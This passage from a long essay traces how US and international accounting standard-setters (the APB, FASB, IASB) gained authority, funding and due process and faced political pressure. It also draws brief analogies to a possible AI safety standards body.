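|---|---|---|
| Members | 21, part-time and mostly from audit firms | 18 to 21, part-time and mostly from audit firms |
| Vote needed | Two-thirds | Two-thirds |
| Output | 51 bulletins | 21 opinions by the end of 1971 |
| Competing methods | Widely tolerated | Widely tolerated at first; fewer after 1964 |
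| Force | Not binding, though a company had to justify a departure | From late 1964, departures had to appear in the notes or the audit report |
| Main weaknesses | Divided firms; reluctance to ban accepted methods | Doubts about independence; slow research; reversals by the SEC and Congress |

The new board was busier than its predecessor, but its members still worked for the firms whose clients would have to follow its opinions. It faced its first serious test three years after it began.

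### The investment tax credit

The Revenue Act of 1962 gave companies a tax credit for buying new equipment, which the Kennedy administration hoped would encourage investment. A company that bought a $1 million machine with a ten-year life, for example, might receive a 7% credit, which would cut its tax bill by $70,000. But the act also reduced the depreciation the company could deduct by $70,000, which would add $36,400 to its later taxes at the corporate rate of 52%. The net benefit would be $33,600.

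Companies had two ways to report the credit. Under the flow-through method, a company would add the whole $33,600 to its profit in the first year. Under the deferral method, it would treat the credit as a reduction in the machine's cost, raising profit by $3,360 in each of the ten years. Supporters of deferral reasoned that a company earns money by using a machine, not by buying it. Supporters of flow-through could reply that the credit was a tax cut and belonged in the year the company received it.

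The board chose deferral in Opinion No. 2, which it issued in December 1962, in time for that year's accounts. According to the SEC Historical Society's *Investment Credit Fiasco*, members from four of the eight largest audit firms dissented, and three of them announced that their firms would not follow the opinion. Officials and businesses protested that companies would have less reason to invest if they couldn't report the benefit immediately.

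In January 1963, the SEC acknowledged the board's conclusion in *Accounting Series Release No. 096* (1963) but allowed companies to use either method. Without the SEC's support, the board could not hold the dissenting firms to its decision.

Congress weakened the board's case further in 1964 by repealing the cut in depreciation deductions, so the company in the example would now keep the full $70,000. In March the board issued Opinion No. 4, which accepted flow-through. Spacek, now a member, dissented. He complained that neither the board nor the SEC had expressed any concern for investors, and that they were approving the kind of accounting that had led to the crash of 1929.

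The board tried again to require deferral in 1967 and 1971. The second attempt ended when Congress barred any requirement that taxpayers use a particular method of accounting for the credit in reports under a federal agency's jurisdiction.

The dispute is the clearest evidence that the board could not enforce its rules on its own. Even when the required majority of members agreed on a defensible rule, the rule could fail because large firms refused to follow it and the SEC declined to insist. A similar body for AI would have the same weakness. For example, it might tell developers to report how often attacks succeed within ten attempts, only for several of the largest to keep reporting results for single attempts.

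### The Wheat Committee

The board recovered for a while. In October 1964 the Institute's governing council told members to ensure that companies disclosed any departure from an opinion. The SEC pressed the board to deal with particular abuses, and sometimes began drafting its own rules. For example, some companies reported earnings per share without allowing for securities that could later become shares. SEC staff outlined a rule, and the board followed with an opinion in 1966 and a stronger one in 1969. The board issued nine opinions from 1969 to 1971, as many as in the previous five years.

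But a wave of mergers and new share issues in the late 1960s brought more criticism of company accounts. In March 1971 the AICPA appointed seven people to study how the profession should set its rules. Francis Wheat, a lawyer and former SEC commissioner, chaired the group, and practicing accountants were in the minority.

A year later, the group reported that part-time members would always face doubts about their independence from clients and could not give urgent problems continuous attention. The research program had also fallen behind. The board had authorized 24 studies since 1959 and published 11 of them, and it had issued five of its eight major opinions since 1968 without a published study to support them.

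Wheat's group considered handing rule-setting to government. It concluded that public agencies were more open to political pressure, and cited Congress's intervention over the tax credit in 1971. That example is weak, since the body Congress overrode was private. The group's better argument was the slow pace of railroad accounting reform. The SEC itself also preferred to keep a private board.

The AICPA report proposed replacing the Accounting Principles Board with the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB). Its seven members would be salaried, work full-time and give up all other business affiliations. Only four would come from public accounting practice. A separate foundation would appoint them and raise the money. The report estimated the cost at $2.5 million to $3 million a year, about the same as the old board's. Audit firms had been covering some $2.1 million of the old board's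 cost through partners' and staff time and travel. FASB replaced the old board in 1973.

### How much did crisis do?

The crash of 1929, which is often said to have frightened companies into common rules, did matter. The exchange had turned down the Institute's help before the crash but accepted it afterwards, and the losses gave Congress a reason to pass the Securities Acts.

The effort began before the crash. In 1926 the stock exchange appointed a full-time official to work with its listing committee, and it was already urging companies to publish audited accounts. After the crash, accountants agreed mostly on disclosure and consistency. Forty years later, the profession was still trying to reduce the number of acceptable accounting methods.

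*The Search for Accounting Principles* (Storey, 1964) describes three waves of interest in writing down accounting principles. The first began around 1930 and stopped with the Second World War, when accountants turned to other work. The second followed criticism of wartime practices, such as reserves that companies used to smooth their profits. The third began in 1957, when Spacek and other accountants proposed reforms, and it produced the Accounting Principles Board. No crash prompted it. Storey quotes nearly identical complaints from 1936, 1949 and 1958 about the lack of an authoritative code.

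Crises explain when reform became possible better than they explain how much agreement followed. Companies had to satisfy an agency that could reject their accounts, and they had to hire auditors who reported against accepted principles. Practice converged faster after 1964, once auditors had to ensure that departures from the board's opinions were disclosed and the SEC was pressing for specific changes. The tax credit dispute supports the view that this pressure mattered, because the board failed when the SEC withdrew its support. But the evidence comes from one country, and several of these changes overlapped, so it can't show how much each contributed.

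Wheat's group said that leaving accounting standards in private hands required a tradition of setting them and a well-organized profession that wanted the process to succeed. American accountants had a profession in 1932 and built the tradition over the next forty years, while AI safety has little of either so far.

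## Who controls a private standard-setter?

The Wheat group's plan gave FASB's members salaries and made them cut their business ties, but it could not give their standards legal force. That force comes from the SEC, which gets its authority from Congress. Both can overrule FASB, and together they decide whether it receives most of its income.

### How FASB's standards get legal force

Since 1938 the SEC had required a company's accounting methods to have "substantial authoritative support." In December 1973, in Accounting Series Release No. 150, it announced that FASB's standards had such support and that methods contrary to them did not.

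For almost thirty years the arrangement was only SEC policy. Congress wrote it into law in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 108 of the act, which amended the statute reproduced in OpenJurist's *Special powers of Commission*, lets the SEC recognize a body's accounting principles as "generally accepted" if the body:

- is a private organization;
- has trustees who serve the public interest, most of whom do not work for a registered audit firm and have not done so for two years;
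- receives its funding under section 109, which sets up a compulsory fee;
- has procedures for promptly considering, by majority vote, the changes that new accounting issues and business practices require;
- considers the need to keep standards current, and how far convergence with international standards would serve the public interest and protect investors.

The SEC must also conclude that the body can improve financial reporting and the protection of investors.

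The second criterion limits the influence of auditors but not of preparers, the companies that must follow the standards. Executives of those companies could hold every trustee seat without violating it. A similar test for an AI standard-setter would keep evaluation firms, but not developers, from dominating the trustees.

FASB and its parent, the Financial Accounting Foundation, asked for recognition 17 days after the act became law. The SEC (2003) granted it the following April. Relying partly on what the foundation had told it, the SEC found that the foundation met the test for trustees. It also found that FASB was capable of improving financial reporting. FASB did not yet have the required funding, but the SEC recognized it anyway so that it could start arranging the fee. Huber (2015) argues in *The SEC's Ultra Vires Recognition of the FASB* that the commission exceeded its legal powers,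 but the SEC still relies on the 2003 decision.

The SEC gave up none of its own authority. Section 108, as set out in the U.S. Code's *Accounting standards*, preserves its power to write accounting standards itself. The act doesn't stop it from recognizing a second body either. In the 2003 statement the SEC added several expectations:

- The foundation should tell the SEC before it appoints a trustee or board member, and consider the SEC's views. The final choice remains the foundation's.
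- FASB should deal promptly with issues that SEC staff refer to it. If it can't, it should help the staff find another solution.
- FASB should make its staff and information available when the SEC asks.
- The SEC will monitor FASB's procedures and results, and may revise its recognition.

In return, the SEC promised not to dictate the outcome of FASB's projects, provided that the conclusions protect investors. This condition leaves the SEC broad discretion, because it judges what protects investors. The SEC noted that it had rarely rejected a FASB standard. It did so in 1978, over oil and gas accounting. But few rejections are weak evidence of independence, because FASB may avoid proposals it expects the SEC to refuse.

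The SEC has also influenced who oversees FASB. In 1996 it reached an agreement with the foundation to change the mix of trustees, and the foundation appointed three new ones. According to the SEC's annual report that year, the aim was to include more people without a special interest in the outcome of standard-setting.

The trustees can make it easier or harder for FASB to issue standards without prohibiting any particular one. FASB originally needed five votes out of seven to issue a standard, so three members could block one. The trustees lowered the requirement to four votes in 1977, raised it back to five in 1991 to slow down controversial standards, and returned it to four in 2002, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Finding the Right Structure*. They also cut the board to five members in 2008 and restored the other two seats in 2010.

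### Who pays for FASB?

Before 2003, FASB depended on sales of its publications and on donations, many of them from audit firms and the companies whose accounts it regulated. Section 109 replaced the donations with a fee on companies whose securities trade publicly. Each company's share is:

fee owed = total fee × (company's average market value ÷ average market value of all paying companies)

If the total fee were $30 million, a company with 0.5% of the combined market value would owe $150,000. Operating companies generally pay nothing if their average market value is $75 million or less, according to the PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In 2024, 8,706 companies paid $42.9 million, an average of just under $5,000 each, and none could legally withhold the money because it disliked a standard.

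The government still has a say through the SEC, which reviewed FASB's budget and accounting support fee for 2025. The trustees approved the budget in November 2024 and sent it to the SEC three days later. The SEC's *Order Regarding Review of Financial Accounting Standards Board ("FASB") Accounting Support Fee* (2025), issued in January, found the fee consistent with the law. The foundation told the SEC that it accepts no contributions from the accounting profession. FASB may earn other income, such as from publications, unless the SEC decides that the source would threaten FASB's actual or perceived independence.

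Under the statute, the fee is not public money, but the White House budget office has determined that automatic federal spending cuts apply to FASB's use of it.

The 2026 review went smoothly. CFO Dive reported that the SEC approved a fee 11% below the previous year's $32.8 million, while FASB's budget fell only from just over $56 million to $55.3 million. The fee therefore came to about $29.2 million, and FASB needed other sources to fund nearly half its spending. The budget removed three permanent technical posts and added two fellows.

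The SEC has more power over the budget of the PCAOB, which oversees auditors, than over FASB's. The law gives both bodies a compulsory fee, but it requires the SEC's approval for the PCAOB's budget and leaves FASB's budget to its trustees. The SEC also used its power over the PCAOB much more forcefully, cutting the board's 2026 budget by 9.4% and its fee by 18.4%. Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor at Hofstra University, thought the SEC wanted FASB to do more with less money and the PCAOB simply to do less.

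### The accounting profession's own criteria

Accountants decide separately whose standards they will accept. The AICPA designates the bodies whose standards its members may treat as GAAP. One is the Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board (FASAB), which writes accounting standards for the US government itself. FASAB's *Rules of Procedure* (2026) reproduces the AICPA's five criteria:

| Criterion | What the AICPA expects of the body |
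|---|---|
| Independence | Freedom from undue influence by its constituency |
| Due process and standards | A documented, open process that aims at timely standards and full, fair and comparable disclosure |
| Domain and authority | A constituency that no other designated body serves, and which generally accepts its standards |
| Human and financial resources | Enough money, and knowledgeable members and staff |
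| Comprehensiveness and consistency | A comprehensive approach, with concepts consistent with those of other designated bodies |

Unlike section 108, these criteria do not require a private organization. FASAB's sponsors are the Treasury secretary, the White House budget director and the head of Congress's audit agency. The Treasury also prepares the government's consolidated accounts. The AICPA has accepted this arrangement since 1999, so it evidently doesn't regard government sponsorship as undue influence in itself.

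The first and third criteria can conflict. A board free from its constituents' influence may issue a standard they refuse to accept, as the Accounting Principles Board did with the investment tax credit. The word "undue" allows some influence, but the criteria don't specify how much.

### The IASB answers to many governments

The IASB has no equivalent of the SEC. Its parent, the IFRS Foundation, answers to a Monitoring Board of securities regulators and other public authorities, which approves the foundation's trustees. The trustees appoint the IASB's members. Each jurisdiction decides whether its companies must use the IASB's standards, and can leave out parts it dislikes. In 2004, the European Union left out passages of the standard on financial instruments.

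| | FASB | IASB |
|---|---|---|
| Public overseer | SEC | Monitoring Board |
| Who makes the standards binding | SEC | Each jurisdiction |
| Main outside funding | Compulsory fee on listed companies | Contributions, many of them voluntary |
| How a government can apply pressure | The SEC can override a standard; Congress can change the law | A jurisdiction can reject or alter a standard, or stop contributing |

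The IFRS Foundation had revenue of £67.6 million in 2024. According to Ho, in *SEC May Reconsider Foreign Companies' Use of Global Accounting Standards in US*, 61% of it came from contributions and the rest from licensing and other earned income. The contributors include governments and large accounting firms, and Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chair Threatens Global Companies' Accounting Flexibility* (2025) notes fears that they could influence the standards.

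The IFRS Foundation (2025) reported that just over a quarter of the jurisdictions requiring its accounting standards help to fund the IASB. A country can use the standards whether or not it contributes, so each has a reason to leave the cost to others. This makes the countries that do pay harder to replace, and their threats to stop paying more effective.

### Stock options, 1993 to 2004

FASB's longest political fight was over employee stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. Technology companies in particular paid employees with them. Under a 1972 rule, a company usually measured an option's cost as the share price on the grant date minus the price the employee would have to pay. Most companies set the two prices equal, so the measured cost was zero.

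Suppose a company grants options on one million shares at $20, the current price, and employees must stay four years to use them. Using a pricing model, the company values each option at $8, because the share price may rise. Under the old rule the company reports no expense. In June 1993 FASB proposed that companies charge the value of the options against profit, which in this case would be $8 million over four years, or $2 million a year. A company that had reported an annual profit of $10 million would report $8 million, before any effect on taxes.

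FASB received more than 1,700 letters, most of them hostile. Companies argued that nobody could value the options reliably and that lower reported profits would make it harder for young firms to raise money. The publisher Malcolm Forbes Jr. wrote to FASB's chair in January 1994 that accounting was "too important to leave to the accountants". In May the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a nonbinding resolution against the proposal. That autumn Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill requiring the SEC to vote for any FASB standard before it could take effect.

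FASB gave way in December 1994. Its final standard, issued in October 1995, encouraged companies to report the expense but let them show its effect in a note instead. FASB acknowledged in the standard that it chose disclosure to end a divisive debate, not because it thought disclosure was the best answer. Arthur Levitt, the SEC chair, had urged FASB to retreat and later called doing so his biggest mistake in office.

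The Enron and WorldCom scandals changed the politics of expensing stock options. From the summer of 2002, large companies, including Coca-Cola, began to report the expense voluntarily. The IASB required it in February 2004, and FASB proposed to do the same in March. This time FASB received more than 14,000 letters. In July the House of Representatives voted 312 to 111 for a bill that would have limited the charge to options held by a company's five top executives. The Senate never voted on the bill, and FASB issued its standard in December.

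FASB won on its second attempt with much the same accounting argument. By then it had the compulsory fee, so angry companies could no longer cut their donations. It also had the SEC's support, an international standard that took the same position, and a public that distrusted corporate accounts. One can't tell from this case which of these mattered most. Eleven and a half years passed between the first proposal and the final rule, which shows how long political opposition can delay a standard.

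### Two changes during the financial crisis

In the autumn of 2008 the IASB faced the same kind of pressure but had only days to respond. Banks held bonds whose prices had collapsed. A bank had to report the fall in price as a loss straight away if it classed a bond as a trading asset, but could keep the bond on its books near its original cost if it classed it as a loan and didn't expect borrowers to default.

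American rules let banks move assets out of the trading category in rare circumstances, but the IASB's did not. European leaders demanded equal treatment, and officials threatened to change the rule themselves. On October 13 the IASB allowed such transfers, with its trustees' agreement, without publishing an exposure draft for public comment. The EU adopted the change two days later.

Banks that acted before November could also backdate a transfer to July 1, which American rules did not allow. Suppose a bond was worth €100 million on July 1 and €80 million on September 30. A bank could decide in October to treat it as a loan as of July 1, at €100 million, and report none of the €20 million loss for the quarter. Deutsche Bank disclosed that its transfers kept €845 million of losses out of its third-quarter results. Without them, it would have reported a large loss instead of a pre-tax profit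 of €93 million.

Europe's complaint about unequal rules was reasonable, but it doesn't explain the backdating. The trustees later amended the foundation's constitution so that the IASB could shorten the public comment period in an emergency but not skip it.

FASB came under similar pressure the next spring. Congress had ordered the SEC to study fair-value accounting, which reports assets at current market prices. In December 2008 the SEC advised against suspending it, but recommended more guidance for inactive markets and a review of how companies recorded lasting falls in value. On March 12, 2009, members of a House subcommittee told FASB's chair, Robert Herz, that Congress would act if FASB did not do so within weeks. FASB published proposals five days later, took comments until April 1 and voted on April 2.

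One change gave companies more guidance on when a market price came from distressed sales and deserved less weight. The other split certain losses in two. Suppose a bank paid $100 for a bond that now trades at $60, and it expects defaults to cost it $10. If the bank judged the fall to be lasting, the old rule required it to deduct the whole $40 from profit. Under the new rule, a bank that did not intend to sell, and probably would not have to, deducted only the $10 from profit and recorded the other $30 in a separate part of the accounts.

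The bank's reported net worth fell by $40 either way, and investors could still see both amounts. But profit looked better, and regulators generally ignored the $30 when they calculated how much capital a bank had. FASB approved the second change by three votes to two.

The SEC had already recommended work on both ideas, so neither originated with the subcommittee. But legislators set the timetable, and FASB gave the public about two weeks to comment on rules that affected the results of every large American bank. FASB at least kept its public process, whereas the IASB had abandoned its own. FASB's secure funding gave it little protection, because the threat was legislation.

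### Studies of lobbying and of board members

Beyond these famous cases, researchers have looked for subtler influence in ordinary rule-making, mainly by studying the comment letters that companies and auditors send about proposed standards.

*Economic Consequences of Accounting for Stock-Based Compensation* (Dechow, Hutton and Sloan, 1996) compared companies that wrote against the 1993 proposal to expense stock options with similar companies that did not. The opponents used options more heavily, especially to pay their top executives. The paper found little support for the companies' usual explanation, that the expense would make it harder to raise capital. Concern about scrutiny of executives' pay fits the evidence better, though this kind of comparison can't establish a motive.

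Karthik Ramanna, an accounting scholar then at Harvard, examined a dispute over how to account for mergers. A company that buys another often pays more than the identifiable assets are worth and records the excess as goodwill. Under a method called pooling, merging companies could avoid recording it. In 1999, FASB proposed to abolish pooling and make companies write off goodwill over at most 20 years, so $100 million of goodwill would reduce profit by at least $5 million a year. Members of Congress objected. The final standards of 2001 abolished pooling but dropped the annual charge. Companies would write goodwill down only when it had lost value, a judgment that depends heavily on managers' estimates.

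In *The Implications of Unverifiable Fair-Value Accounting* (2008), Ramanna found a link between political donations from companies that wanted to keep pooling and the members of Congress who had pressed FASB. Companies were also more likely to support the new test if it would give their managers more discretion. Ramanna concluded that FASB had adopted the test in response to political pressure. The evidence is consistent with that, but donors often give to politicians who already agree with them, and some investors also saw no useful information in the annual write-off.

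Allen and Ramanna (2013), in *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting*, studied how board members' backgrounds relate to the standards they propose. They used the largest audit firms' comment letters to score FASB's proposals since 1973 on relevance (whether the information helps investors decide) and reliability (whether others can verify it). Members who had worked in financial services tended to propose standards that the auditors considered more relevant but less reliable, partly because these members favored fair value. The result held when they removed any one standard-setter from the data.

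Those members may sincerely have thought market values were more useful because they had valued securities for a living, so the study doesn't show that they were doing favors for banks. The sample of board members is small, and auditors have their own reasons to prefer figures that are easy to check. Still, the study suggests that cutting members' financial ties does not remove the outlook they acquired at work. FASB's next chair, Hillary Salo, is a former partner at the audit firm KPMG, according to *Financial Accounting Foundation Names Next Chair of FASB* (2026). An AI board that recruited from developers would get people who know how the tests work, and would probably also get the developers' view of which risks are worth measuring.

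Ramanna's book *Political Standards* (2015) argues more broadly that companies and auditors can influence accounting rules because they have the expertise and a strong interest in doing so, while the public rarely notices. The stock option dispute fits this theory awkwardly, because it became very public and most senators still sided with the companies.

Lobbying can also give a board information that it needs. FASB's defenders made this argument in a 1977 reply to a critical study, which the SEC Historical Society has preserved. The study had objected to the board's informal meetings with outsiders, and the defenders replied that these meetings gave the board information it might not get otherwise. Lobbying by AI developers is likely to be informative too, because they hold most of the records of how their safeguards perform.

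### New pressure in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 SEC chair Paul Atkins put pressure on the IASB through foreign companies listed in the United States. Since 2007 the SEC has let these companies report under the IASB's standards without also showing what their results would be under GAAP. Ho quotes Atkins's warning that the SEC might review that decision if the IASB did not receive "full, stable funding". Stable funding had been one of the SEC's reasons for the 2007 decision.

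The threat covers a lot of companies. Foreign companies listed in the US had a combined market value of more than $14 trillion in December 2025, and those using the IASB's standards accounted for about three-quarters of that, according to SEC staff figures in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC's Chief Accountant Speaks on SEC and PCAOB Developments*.

Atkins also objected to the IFRS Foundation's priorities. The foundation had created the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) in 2021, and Atkins told the foundation to put the IASB ahead of "specious and speculative issues". The foundation replied that the two boards had separate funding and that neither's standards imposed requirements on the other. Some supporters of a change had a different reason. Dennis Beresford, a former chair of FASB, thought the SEC should consider restoring the GAAP comparison because IFRS and GAAP were no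 longer converging.

The foundation did have a funding problem. Bloomberg Government's *Global Accounting, ESG Body Cuts Costs, Seeks Funding* (2026) reported that it lost £1.6 million in 2024 and, after heavy cost-cutting, had a surplus of £1.7 million in 2025. In March 2026 the chair of its trustees told the European Parliament that the EU's contribution had not kept pace with inflation, according to Bloomberg Tax's *EU Urged to Boost Funding for Global Accounting Standard-Setter* (2026).

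In August the IFRS Foundation (2026) announced a five-year plan to seek money from every jurisdiction that uses the accounting standards and from market participants who benefit from them, earn more from licensing, and draw on the IASB's reserves in the meantime. The trustees expect to reduce each board to ten members from 2028. The foundation began its efficiency program in 2024, so Atkins's warning can't have prompted it. The plan contains no compulsory fee, which the foundation has no power to impose.

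FASB received a milder request. On May 5, 2026, the SEC proposed letting public companies report every six months instead of every three. Atkins said FASB should consider amending its rules so that they don't force companies to disclose immaterial information in interim reports, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Draws Accounting Board Into Semiannual Reporting Plan* (2026). FASB had issued an updated list of interim disclosures only five months earlier. Its chair, Richard Jones, said existing standards worked for both quarterly and six-month results, but called it a fair question whether the disclosures should change.

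Jones was firmer with companies. Some wanted to delay a 2024 standard that makes them break down their major expenses. Bloomberg Law's *Accounting Leader Reiterates Corporate Expense Rules Deadline* (2026) reported that Jones told them in June to work toward the existing deadline. But Congress can still put pressure on FASB. By September 2025 its Republican leaders had threatened FASB's budget over a standard on disclosing income taxes. The compulsory fee keeps companies from cutting off FASB's funding, but Congress created the fee and can restrict it.

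### The case for political control

Some of this pressure is legitimate. Nobody elects FASB's members, yet their decisions affect how companies pay employees, how much banks can lend and what investors learn. Charles Horngren, a member of the Accounting Principles Board, argued in *The Marketing of Accounting Standards* (1973) that setting standards is a social decision that depends on politics as much as logic. On this view, a board has to persuade the people its rules affect, and elected officials should be able to correct it.

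David Solomons, an accounting professor, replied in *The Politicization of Accounting* (1978) by comparing accounting to mapmaking. A government may want drivers to take a different route, but a map that hides a road to achieve this is no longer useful as a map. If Congress wants to help companies that pay in options, it can give them a tax break and leave the expense in the accounts.

The two arguments conflict less if accountability applies to the board's mandate and procedures, and neutrality to its measurements. In December 2025, for example, the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, urged FASB to strengthen its analysis of costs and benefits without prescribing an answer. Some choices still involve both accountability and neutrality. How much detail companies should disclose depends partly on what is useful and partly on who should bear the cost.

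The form of intervention also affects who can be held accountable. When Congress passes a law or the SEC overrules a standard, it acts under its own name, and voters or courts can hold it responsible. In March 2009, by contrast, a few members of one subcommittee set a deadline for FASB to change its rules. Congress never voted on the changes, and FASB issued them as its own.

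## How is an accounting standard written and interpreted?

The two weeks that FASB allowed for comments in March 2009 were exceptional. The IASB normally allows 120 days, and the comment period is one step in a process that often takes years. The IFRS Foundation's *Due Process Handbook* (2026) sets out the full process for the IASB and its sister board for sustainability disclosure. The foundation followed a similar procedure for the new edition of the handbook. According to *Amendments to the Due Process Handbook* (2026), it published proposals in December 2024, received 39 comment letters and approved the revised text in March 2026.

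### From a problem to a standard

At least every five years, the IASB asks the public which problems it should work on. It can add a project at other times by a simple majority vote in a public meeting, but it has to consult its advisers first if the project is major. It should take on a project only if it expects the improvement in reporting to be worth the cost.

The staff then do research, collecting evidence that companies report something badly and looking for remedies. The board can stop there if the problem turns out to be small. For a major project, it normally publishes a discussion paper, which describes the possible approaches and gives the board's preliminary views.

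The board then develops an exposure draft, which is the full text of the proposed standard with the reasons for it. Members debate the draft in public, usually using staff papers they receive ten days ahead. The public normally has 120 days to respond. For a narrow and urgent matter, a committee of trustees that oversees the process can approve a comment period as short as 30 days. A shorter period needs the consent of 75% of all the trustees, and the board can't skip the comment period.

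After the comment deadline, the board reconsiders the issues. It is supposed to weigh the letters by their evidence rather than their number. Investors send relatively few letters, so the board also has to seek their views through meetings or surveys. If the text has changed a great deal, the board considers whether to publish a second draft. It asks whether people had a chance to comment on the new material and whether it would learn anything from another round of comments.

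Finally, the members vote by ballot on the complete text. Writing out the text sometimes reveals that an earlier decision was less clear than it seemed, and the members then return to it at a public meeting. A member who votes against a standard must publish the reasons. Members can't approve a standard and dissent from part of it, so they have to decide whether the standard as a whole improves reporting.

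The board publishes its reasoning with the standard and, if the standard is a major one, an analysis of the likely costs and benefits. It sets an effective date that gives companies time to prepare and governments time to change their laws. It normally begins a review within five years of that date to check whether the benefits and costs are what it expected.

| Step | Must the board do it? | Usual minimum comment period |
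|---|---|---|
| Consultation on the work plan | Yes | 120 days |
| Discussion paper for a major project | Comply or explain | 120 days |
| Advisory group for a major project, public hearings, fieldwork | Comply or explain | None |
| Exposure draft | Yes | 120 days |
| Second exposure draft | Must consider it | 90 days |
| Review of a new standard or major amendment | Yes | 120 days |

"Comply or explain" means that the board may skip a step if it gives the oversight committee its reasons. Fieldwork is the step an AI standard-setter should be least willing to skip. The IASB's staff may ask companies to apply a draft to actual contracts, to see whether the companies understand it the same way. An AI board could ask two testing teams to apply a draft rule for counting successful attacks to the same model. If one team reported a success rate of 1% and the other 6%, the rule would need more work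 before anyone relied on it.

Anyone can complain that the board has broken its procedures, and the foundation posts the complaint and the response on its website. If the complaint comes before the board has issued the standard, the board can't complete that stage of the project until the trustees or their committee have dealt with it. But a breach does not invalidate a standard, and the trustees can't treat their disagreement with the accounting as a breach. These limits protect the board's technical independence, but they also mean that someone who proves a serious breach may get only an extra round of consultation.

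### How many votes does a standard need?

To issue an exposure draft or a standard, the IASB needs eight votes if it has 13 or fewer members and nine if it has 14. An abstention counts as a vote against.

Members may discuss technical matters privately in small groups, but never in a group large enough to block a standard. On a board of 14, where a standard needs nine votes, six members can block it. Six people who agreed on a position in private could therefore settle the outcome before the public debate, so only five may attend. In general:

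largest private meeting = number of members − votes needed

| Members | Votes needed | Members who can block a standard | Largest private meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 9 (64%) | 6 | 5 |
| 13 | 8 (62%) | 6 | 5 |
| 12 | 8 (67%) | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 8 (80%) | 3 | 2 |

The trustees expect to cut each board to ten members from 2028. If they keep the current voting rule, a standard will need 80% support, and any three members will be able to block it. The limit on private meetings wouldn't by itself prevent a series of small meetings that together included the whole board.

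FASB makes it easier to pass a standard, requiring votes from only four of its seven members, though at times it has required five. When FASB's trustees last lowered the requirement, in 2002, they also considered a smaller board and shorter comment periods but adopted neither, according to the Journal of Accountancy (2002).

When the trustees cut the board to five members in 2008, they reconsidered the voting rule but kept the simple majority. *Can Bob Herz Make the Trains Run on Time* (2008) reports their worry that a single member could hold up a standard if it needed four votes out of five. Blocking a standard would actually have taken two members, though any member could have done it once another was opposed.

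A year after that decision, under pressure from Congress, FASB voted three to two to change how banks reported certain losses. The change would have failed under a four-vote rule. Requiring a supermajority protects existing rules, which can help a board resist a bad change but also makes a bad standard harder to fix.

FASB is also more flexible about comment periods. FASB's *Rules of Procedure* (2011) suggest 60 days or longer for a comprehensive change to a major topic and 25 days or longer for a narrower one. FASB has to consult its trustees before allowing less than 15 days, but doesn't need their consent. Like the IASB, it publishes dissents. Its chair used to control the agenda, but since February 2013 a majority of the board has had to approve any changes in public, according to IAS Plus' *FAF approves change to FASB/GASB agenda-setting process and reappointment of Marc Siegel* (2013).

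### Twelve years for revenue, five weeks for rent

In 2002, FASB and the IASB began a joint project on revenue. American rules differed by industry, so companies could account for similar deals in different ways. The international rules were short and gave little guidance on contracts that combined several products. The boards worked on the problem for six years before publishing a discussion paper in December 2008. During that time, they explored measuring customer contracts at fair value but dropped the idea.

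Their exposure draft of June 2010 drew nearly 1,000 letters. Under the draft, a company would record revenue when the customer obtained control of what it was buying. Builders found this hard to apply. Suppose a contractor builds a $30 million plant on a customer's land over three years and does a third of the work each year. If the customer obtains control only when the plant is finished, the contractor reports no revenue for two years and $30 million in the third. If the customer obtains control as the work proceeds, the contractor reports $10 million a year.

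The boards published a second draft in November 2011 with clearer tests. One was whether the work creates or improves something that the customer controls while the work is under way. A plant built on the customer's land would normally pass, so the contractor would report $10 million a year. The boards published the second draft, which their procedures didn't require, because revenue matters to almost every company.

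FASB's members backed the revenue recognition standard by five to one in November 2013, according to FM magazine's *Historic revenue recognition standard takes big step forward* (2013). FASB and the IASB issued the standard the following May and later postponed its effective date by a year, to 2018. The IASB completed its review of the standard in 2024, 22 years after the project began.

The second project concerned rent that landlords waived or postponed in the spring of 2020 for tenants whose businesses had closed in the pandemic. Under the IASB's lease standard, a tenant had to examine each contract to see whether the concession changed the lease. If it did, the tenant had to recalculate its debt to the landlord with a new interest rate. A retailer with hundreds of shops might have had to do this hundreds of times while its offices were closed.

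On April 24 the IASB proposed to let tenants skip that examination. It allowed 14 days for comment and issued the final amendment on May 28.

| | Revenue | Rent concessions |
|---|---|---|
| Work begins | 2002 | April 2020 |
| Discussion paper | December 2008 | None |
| First exposure draft | June 2010 | April 24, 2020 |
| Second exposure draft | November 2011 | None |
| Final text | May 28, 2014 | May 28, 2020 |
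| In force | 2018 | June 1, 2020, with earlier use allowed |

Even a short consultation helped. The draft relief covered only rent due in 2020, but after the comments the board extended it to payments due by June 30, 2021. Because the pandemic continued, the board had to add another year in March 2021.

The fast route also made accounts somewhat less comparable, because the relief was optional and two retailers with identical concessions could report different results. A company that used the relief had to disclose this, but readers couldn't work out what its accounts would have looked like without it. The board also held no hearings and issued no second draft, so it had little opportunity to discover side effects.

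The IASB could accept these drawbacks because the amendment was temporary, applied only to tenants and saved them work. The amendment is therefore weak evidence that a board could impose a new measurement in five weeks. An AI standard-setter might quickly postpone a deadline or exempt a type of model, but writing a rule on how to test for dangerous capabilities would be much more like the revenue project.

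The three comment periods took up only about 14 months of that project's twelve years. Most of the remaining time went on working out an answer that both boards could accept and that suited industries from software to construction. An AI board that halved its comment periods would save some months but would still have to work out an answer.

### Answering questions about existing rules

FASB's staff had dealt with rent concessions even faster. They published an answer on April 10, 2020, without first issuing an exposure draft. It let companies choose whether to treat the concessions as changes to their leases. Such answers are much more common than new standards because companies constantly sign contracts that the writers of a standard didn't foresee.

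FASB created the Emerging Issues Task Force in 1984 to handle such questions. According to the SEC Historical Society's *Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards Setting*, the task force could reach a conclusion if no more than three of its members objected. *FASB Rolling out New Process Next Year* (Lugo, 2023) reports that the task force once dealt with 30 to 40 issues in some years, and that its decisions took effect right after its meetings. FASB gradually brought it under the full process. By 2023 the task force could consider only projects FASB gave it.

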